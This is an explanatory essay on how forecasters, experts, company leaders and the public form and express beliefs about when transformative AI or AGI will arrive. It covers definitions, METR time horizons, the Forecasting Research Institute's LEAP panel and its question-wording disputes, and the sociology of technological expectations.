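# How Communities Form Beliefs About Transformative AI and Judge How Confident to Be

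## What is transformative AI, and who expects it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some communities expect it within years or decades and plan their work, money and lives around it. Others, including many computer scientists, think this expectation is premature or mistaken. The two groups disagree about what machines will be able to do, and just as much about whose judgment to trust and how confident anyone can be about an unprecedented event.

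### The terms

Karnofsky (2016) set out the definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which was deciding where to put its money. Besides the rough version above, he gave a more detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, as a surveillance or autonomous weapons system might.

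Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so a system that only sped up science enormously could qualify even if it remained worse than an ordinary person at much else. The word "transformative" still causes confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consultants already use it for changes within companies, which are far smaller than what Karnofsky means. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the funder's definition misunderstood it.

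Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI able to match or beat skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. The paper also says that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. On that scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on human ability, arguing that human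 cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general.

Suppose two people both say "AGI by 2035". The first means that some laboratory will have a system that passes every test a well-educated adult could pass. The second means that AI will be doing most paid work. In 2034 a company builds a system that passes the tests, but two years later most offices still employ much the same people because firms have been slow to reorganise. The first speaker was right and the second was wrong, though they used the same words and probably thought they agreed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so.

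In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three events that people often conflate when discussing transformative AI: when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when society begins to change measurably. The gaps between these events vary. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. But differing definitions don't explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training,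 in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Much of the recent argument about when transformative AI will arrive relies on one measurement, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and METR also publishes an 80% version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do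 any two-hour job, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project rather than someone who already knows it.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable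 Tasks* (2026). Even within software, some increases in task length are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Time horizons are therefore evidence about when transformative AI might arrive, but predicting a date from them takes further argument.

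### Probability spread over dates

People in these communities call such a forecast a timeline. A properly stated timeline spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, figures that *Timeline of AI timelines* lists among many others. The median of a forecast is the date by which the accumulated probability reaches one half, here about 2060. The median alone leaves out the chance of more than 10% that Karnofsky gave to transformative AI arriving within fifteen years, which is ample reason to act if the stakes are high enough, and the chance of about one in three that it arrives after 2100 or not at all.

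Even if the two people who say "AGI by 2035" agree on a definition, one may mean that it is slightly more likely than not and the other that it is almost certain.

The same language works for quantities. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as about 15, and her 80th as about 40. This means she thought there was a one in five chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours, and a one in five chance that it would be above about 40.

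Some forecasters now expect important milestones within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks one it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. That milestone is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, though the lower end of the range means it is more likely not to arrive by then.

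One way to judge probabilities like 35% is by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70%, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Whether it rains on any single day is very little evidence of the forecaster's calibration. Calibration is also only part of skill, because a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but nearly useless.

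### The groups

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. Whether the change would be good is a separate dispute, and the people who most fear AI often share this expectation with those who most welcome it.

The rationalists are a community that formed around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Effective altruists apply a similar outlook to charity, asking where money or a career will do the most good. Many of them focused on the risks of advanced AI long before the subject was widely discussed. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under human control. Some work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction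 from AI, and many work at the companies building it.

Staff at the leading laboratories also expect transformative AI, and building it is close to being their job. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out. People who want faster development, some under the name "effective accelerationism", regard delay as the real danger. The investor Marc Andreessen is the best known of them, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes him as treating acceleration as a moral duty. However, he may expect less from AI than the people he argues with. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that Andreessen thinks AI will be transformative in the way the internet was, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*).

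Superforecasters are on the list because of their forecasting record rather than any view about AI. They earned top results in forecasting tournaments on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Researchers like to compare their answers with those of domain experts, whom they select for their knowledge of the subject.

The best-known academic sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a technology like electricity, with large effects that take decades to spread through an economy. Other academics doubt that AGI is a coherent goal, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes that case. Sceptics of transformative AI can still think AI is important and useful. Fisher and Severini cite studies showing that most people understand little about how AI works and rely on metaphors and cues from prominent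 figures. They don't think experts are very different, because they believe experts' disagreement over whether AI will transform society rests less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history and how technologies change.

### How the idea travelled

The core argument dates to 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine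 to be built by 2000.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, popularized the name "singularity" for the idea. John von Neumann had reportedly spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history, and in 1983 Vinge declared in print that one was coming. A decade later he wrote a paper on it for NASA, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, in which he quoted Good's passage at length. By Fisher and Severini's account, he also added a new claim, that competition would push people to build such machines whatever the danger, because the first to succeed stood to gain so much. Vinge thought the outcome inevitable, whereas Good had argued only about what would follow if someone built a certain machine.

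The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further, arguing that although any single technology grows fast and then levels off, a faster-growing one replaces it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He extended this curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. By then small groups had also taken up the idea, including the extropians of the 1990s, who seriously discussed AI and mind uploading. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about. He now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, presented superintelligence as likely rather than certain, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider elite readership.

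These communities had close ties to the AI laboratories, many of them through personal acquaintance. Legg, who had coined "AGI" for the second time, co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start the company. When Karnofsky was working out his views in 2016, he relied most on three junior researchers he had met through effective altruism and its charity evaluator GiveWell, and he warned readers that they were not a representative sample. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025.

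Governments came to the subject last. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories included the pioneering AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and told governments to take the scientists' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented the view of one side in a debate among experts as the verdict of experts in general.

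### An event that may happen only once

Forecasters of transformative AI cannot learn from their mistakes every day, as weather forecasters can, because the event has no precedent and may happen only once. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody, however expert, has a track record of predicting AGI, and that being well calibrated on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on a transformative event.

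The arrival of AGI would not settle much either. Suppose one person gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and another gives it 90%. If it comes by then, the result favours the second by three to one; if it does not, it favours the first by seven to one. That is some evidence, but it is a single observation, and the two may not agree on whether AGI has come, because people now use the term in different ways. Most people who made forecasts running to 2100 will die before then, and if the most pessimistic forecasters are right, nobody will be alive to check the results.

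In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that the timing of transformative AI looked like the kind of question that is nearly impossible to forecast, but he put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. That period runs until 2036, and the estimate is compatible with transformative AI arriving by then or not. Open Philanthropy made the subject a major priority, also in 2016.

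## What do different groups believe, and how well do surveys capture it?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people roughly once a month what they expect from AI, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Earlier surveys mostly questioned researchers who had published at machine learning conferences, and each recorded their views at a single point in time. LEAP also recruits economists, company staff and policy researchers, and it puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the American public.

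The 339 experts who completed at least one of the institute's first three surveys, which it calls waves, were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. People on both sides of the larger dispute contributed to the project. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the paper.

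Each wave has five or six questions, with background data and rules for deciding the answers later. For one question, experts estimated what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, giving a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. The institute reported the middle of those medians, 18%. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The "median expert" in these results is therefore the middle answer to one question, and a different expert may well give the middle answer to the next.

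### When the panel expects AGI

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as a person. A footnote summarizes this definition as beating "the top human performance", which would be a harder test.

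Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. They did not forecast when the system itself would exist. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, assuming that agreement was reached, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

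The median of 2050 applies only to futures in which a majority does come to agree, so it doesn't mean "experts expect AGI by 2050", though the institute's own heading comes close to that reading. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065), so the date is roughly 2057. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

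The 2057 figure is approximate, partly because of the interpolation and partly because it combines two medians that may come from different people. Suppose one expert answers 95% and 2050, a second 80% and 2090, and a third 40% and 2040. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey. But the second expert reaches an overall chance of 50% only in the 2090s, and the third doesn't reach it before 2100. The median of their three dates is therefore in the 2090s, about four decades later than 2057. The real answers probably distort the result less than these do, but we would need the individual responses to know how far off 2057 is.

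Even allowing for a wide margin of error, the panel's estimate is far from the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. LEAP's extra conditions explain some of the gap, since a system could exist for years before it became cheap enough and a majority of panelists agreed about it, but they can hardly explain most of it.

Another wave 8 question comes closer to transformative AI. Panelists gave the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 will match each level of a scale of technologies devised by the writer Nate Silver. Experts on average gave 35% to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11% to something on the scale of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, slightly more than the experts had given the year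 before. However, the institute places the printing press at the same level as agriculture, so some of that probability may cover outcomes that Karnofsky would not have called transformative.

The experts thus give transformation by 2040 a noticeably higher chance than AGI by 2040, for which the implied chance is a little over 20%. This may be consistent, because AI could transform society without passing the AGI test, or pass it before most panelists acknowledge that it has. A few confident people can also pull an average above the median. Or people may give different answers when the same future is described differently.

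### Company leaders and the public

Leaders of AI companies have named much earlier dates, in statements collected by Murphy and colleagues. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly closer to five. Murphy and colleagues give the leaders' range as 2026–2029, though Hassabis's estimate starts in 2030.

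These are remarks to journalists and audiences rather than survey answers, and the speakers gave few probabilities and used their own definitions. They also have companies to promote, which is a reason to discount what they say. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

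The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts where one direction clearly meant faster progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%. But the overall difference was modest. If experts and members of the public were paired at random, the expert would predict faster progress in about 58% of pairs, ignoring ties.

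Waves 8 and 9 allow a comparison of all three groups:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year in which an AI model will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks (wave 8) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years (wave 8) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems (wave 8) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
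| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (wave 8) | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Chance by the end of 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (wave 9) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are, but also thinks a major accident or attack is much less likely. This fits with the other forecasts if many people expect AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad. In 2025, superforecasters tended to expect slower progress than experts did, but they gave earlier dates than the experts on two of the wave 8 questions.

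LEAP offers little support for the common claim that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are believers. Of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The groups are small, so the comparisons may have missed modest differences. But computer scientists and economists each disagree among themselves far more than the professions disagree with each other.

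### Catastrophe and prosperity

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, depending on how capable it becomes by 2030. If AI is no more than a capable assistant by then, the median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold, from a very low base.

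The experts' figures, with no assumption about the speed of progress, are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts them with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Amodei. But Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That covers many outcomes besides extinction, perhaps including some that would kill less than a tenth of humanity. He is clearly more worried than the median expert, but we can't tell how much more because the numbers measure different events.

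In a survey question about regulation, the word "initial" determined whether a later event counted. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

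Wave 10 followed from 16 June to 7 July and covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecasts that American life expectancy in 2100 will be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Under rapid progress, the experts expect advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and see a one in ten chance that growth that year will be 10% or more. They expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat.

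Panelists were told to assume that machines would be as good as the best humans by 2030. The typical expert still expects growth twenty years later to be ordinary by the standards of a developing country, rather than the economic explosion that some people expect. So even if the panel accepted the laboratories' dates, most of its members might still doubt the laboratories' account of what happens next.

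### The wording of the question

Surveys of AI researchers had produced some strange results long before LEAP. The best known comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that their median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116.

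An occupation is made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, or the date for occupations to come first, but it came 69 years later. Perhaps doing a job involves more than doing each of its tasks, and one of LEAP's authors has called it reasonable to dispute that they are equivalent, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. More likely, most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If so, quoting 2047 as the year by which "AI researchers expect AGI" leaves out the survey result that casts doubt on that date.

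Estimates of small probabilities are even less reliable. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds of one in some number, with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The experts' catastrophe forecasts in wave 9 came from a different and better-paid group, but they are also low percentages, so there is little reason to read much into the difference between 1% and 2%.

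### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

LEAP's first wave also had a problem with its wording. Panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A moderate scenario falls between them.

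The institute then asked what percent of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress." Experts' answers for the rapid scenario averaged 23%. When the white paper appeared on 10 November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring that scenario, and cited the figure as evidence that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do.

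Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is consistent with a 70% or a 90% chance that he wins the election. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal took up the argument and found that the institute had mixed up three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The institute had asked for the share, described it in a footnote as a chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and reported it in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

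The difference can be large. Adapting titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of panelists will say "rapid" if it happens and 20% will say so even if it doesn't. She should therefore expect about 36% of panelists to say "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). This is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects if rapid progress doesn't happen, which she thinks is the more likely outcome.

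The problem is worse when working backwards from an expert's answer to her belief. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, she would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If she trusted the panel more, and expected 95% of panelists to say "rapid" if progress was rapid and 5% if it was not, the same answer would mean a 20% chance. The published average could therefore represent very different beliefs, and panelists did not have to explain their opinion of their colleagues.

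Most of them probably never did that calculation. The descriptions run to more than three pages, and titotal suspects that many people had forgotten the exact question by the end and just gave the chance of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this. If everyone had, the original report would have been correct by accident. But some people surely answered the question as written, so the 23% mixes two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

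Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was far too fast. People who expected AI to stagnate had no slower option to choose, and calling so much progress "slow" might make the faster scenarios seem more plausible. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard put its chance of arriving by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That forecast now looks badly wrong for software, given METR's latest time horizons, although METR's tasks are easier to check than most freelance work. This evidence doesn't cover the household robots that load dishwashers, which are also part of the scenario. The complaint about the design doesn't depend on Bouchard's forecast, because a scale should have room for people who expect very little.

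The institute accepted part of this quickly and the rest within weeks. It agreed to make clear that panelists were choosing the best match of three scenarios. By 2 December it had rewritten the disputed sentence to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same correction in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, a coauthor of the paper, defended the form of the question. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate answers. He also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

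Karger is right about the main findings. The wave 8 question about AGI asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, and its answers also put the typical expert well behind the company leaders. Those answers still depend on what panelists think of each other's judgment, but the question doesn't treat a share of the panel as a probability. titotal accepted that scoreable questions are useful and suggested asking panelists both how likely they think rapid progress is and what they expect the panel to say. Answers to the first question can't be used to award prizes for accuracy, but most readers thought those were the answers they were seeing.

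Few readers will compare a summary with the question behind it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about wave 5, arguing that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment had a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services and the subject was how soon AI would beat them.

### Who answers and who declines

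Most people the institute approaches do not take part. Murphy and colleagues grouped people by the list on which the institute found them. By that count, 96 of 881 policy specialists (11%) took part, as did between 8% and 9% of computer scientists and of economists, and 57 of 1,640 people from industry (3.5%).

People who accept the survey invitation differ from those who don't in at least two relevant ways. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original invitees and 28% of respondents, under a deliberately broad definition that includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. These imbalances may not cancel out, because the effective altruism group has long worried about advanced AI, while the laboratory employees are building it.

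The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and more to those from underrepresented groups, until the sample resembles the list of invitees. After weighting, effective altruists make up 12% of the sample and laboratory staff 16%, and the main results hardly change. But weighting assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who didn't. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a few dozen people who didn't respond could hold quite different views without anyone knowing.

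The public sample has a different bias. The institute drew it mainly from people who had worked hard in its earlier online studies, then added older Republicans and people without degrees, and weighted the answers to match the American population. Members earn $8 per survey and typically spend half an hour on it. The forecasts therefore come from unusually patient Americans who have just read a page of background on each question, more than most voters will have read.

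Several experts also skip particular questions because they have inside information. This is proper when there are prizes for accuracy, but it means the panel loses answers from some of the people who know most about those questions.

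## How do promises about a technology become commitments?

When Sam Altman predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term, he was addressing people who might invest in OpenAI, work for it or regulate it, and their response could affect when AGI arrives. The sociology of expectations studies how such claims about a technology's future shape what people do about it now. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Sociologists in this field ask who makes a promise, who acts on it and who loses if it fails, and they mostly leave others to judge whether the technology will work.

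### From promise to requirement

The central idea comes from Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, which argues that promises turn into requirements. If an engineer says that a technology could do something and enough people accept this, the possibility becomes a target. Engineers who miss it have then failed, even though nobody expected it of them a few years earlier. Van Lente followed the process at three scales: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations set the agenda and helped to protect the project; membrane technology, where a community formed around something that was still only a possibility; and the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

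*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial that van Lente co-wrote, is the field's other standard text. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) summarizes it as arguing that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Sociologists call such promises "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains the term as meaning that people who picture a future in a certain way start doing things, such as investing, that help bring it about.

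Promises about AGI have gone through each of these steps. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to try to build safe AGI and to make sure that it benefited all of humanity.

Other people then have to accept the promise by acting on it, which takes much less confidence than believing it. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that the money would support its work on AGI. Microsoft also gained a large customer for its cloud computing business, so it had more than one reason to invest. Even an investor with no other reason can find such an investment attractive while expecting it to fail. For example, an investor might give a company a 5% chance of building AGI, and expect a hundred times the stake if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average return would then be five dollars for each dollar invested. A large investment in AGI therefore shows that someone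 thinks the chance is worth the money, but not necessarily that they think AGI is likely.

A promise becomes a requirement once people have to meet it or plan around it. In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade, and it created a team to work out how to control it within four years. This turned a possible date into a deadline for a group of engineers. AGI also became a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell, and in October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had.

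Promises about a technology attract money and people. OpenAI promised its new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and began hiring. The British government had set aside £100 million that April for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Two months later OpenAI raised $40 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes this as the largest single funding round by a private technology startup to that point.

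Commitments like these can be hard to keep. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year into a planned four, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

A promise can also create requirements for the promiser's rivals. In 1982 the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation programme, which was supposed to produce a new kind of intelligent computer. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists working in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, given the pseudonym "Theodore Prover", recalled that Japan had already taken over the markets for hi-fi systems and motorbikes, that American companies feared computers would be next, and that other governments started programmes of their own. Britain's Alvey programme put a lot of money into AI but called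 it "intelligent knowledge-based systems", avoiding a name that had been in disrepute since a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Prover said that AI researchers hated the new phrase but accepted the funding.

### Who is most certain?

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes uncertainty about a technology as lowest among people who rely on research results without having produced them. He calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who build a technology to have the most confidence in it. Researchers are more uncertain because they have watched experiments fail and know how much judgment went into the results. Outsiders and competitors are also more uncertain, and may have moral, economic or political objections. The certainty trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the research.

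Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Some of the people they interviewed worked close to the research and doubted both the current science and its eventual medical value. Yet scientists in the same field made confident public promises when they needed investment. Brown and Michael explain this by saying that a scientist has two roles, researcher and entrepreneur, and that the entrepreneur is a user of the researcher's knowledge. That is believable, since most people are franker with colleagues than with investors. But it also makes the theory very hard to refute, because the trough will fit whatever scientists say if confident ones are counted as users and doubtful ones as researchers.

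Myanna Lahsen found that the people who produced climate models were hard to separate from the people who used them, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying the models' shortcomings. People who have spent years on a model may know it well but still be too attached to it.

Galanos's interviews from 2017 to 2019 include an example of the trough. A roboticist, "Dalia Virtualia", described a psychologist who wanted to use a desktop robot with autistic children. She and her colleagues told him to leave speech recognition out of his proposal because it did not work on children's voices at the time. The social scientists reviewing proposals for an internal competition wanted him to promise it anyway.

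Another of Galanos's examples is weaker. "Maurice Constructeur" said that the scientists behind deep learning did not fully understand how their systems worked, and Galanos takes this as support for MacKenzie. But Constructeur applied machine learning to construction engineering and did not invent the methods, so according to MacKenzie's theory he should have been among the confident users.

Many of the interviewees admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds. "Aaron Auticous" thought AI's founders had made "motivational statements" more than predictions. They wanted other people to join in, and a carefully hedged claim would not have motivated them. He worried that politicians would mistake such statements for forecasts.

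These specialists were British and spoke several years before ChatGPT, so we can infer little from them about the laboratories now trying to build AGI. If the trough applied there, the researchers who train the models would be less sure about AGI than the executives and investors. LEAP has too few panelists from the big laboratories to test this, but there are at least two reasons to doubt it. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for a job building it, so a laboratory's staff may be believers however close they are to the research. Researchers may also have little idea why a model works and still feel sure that a larger one will work better, because the last several did.

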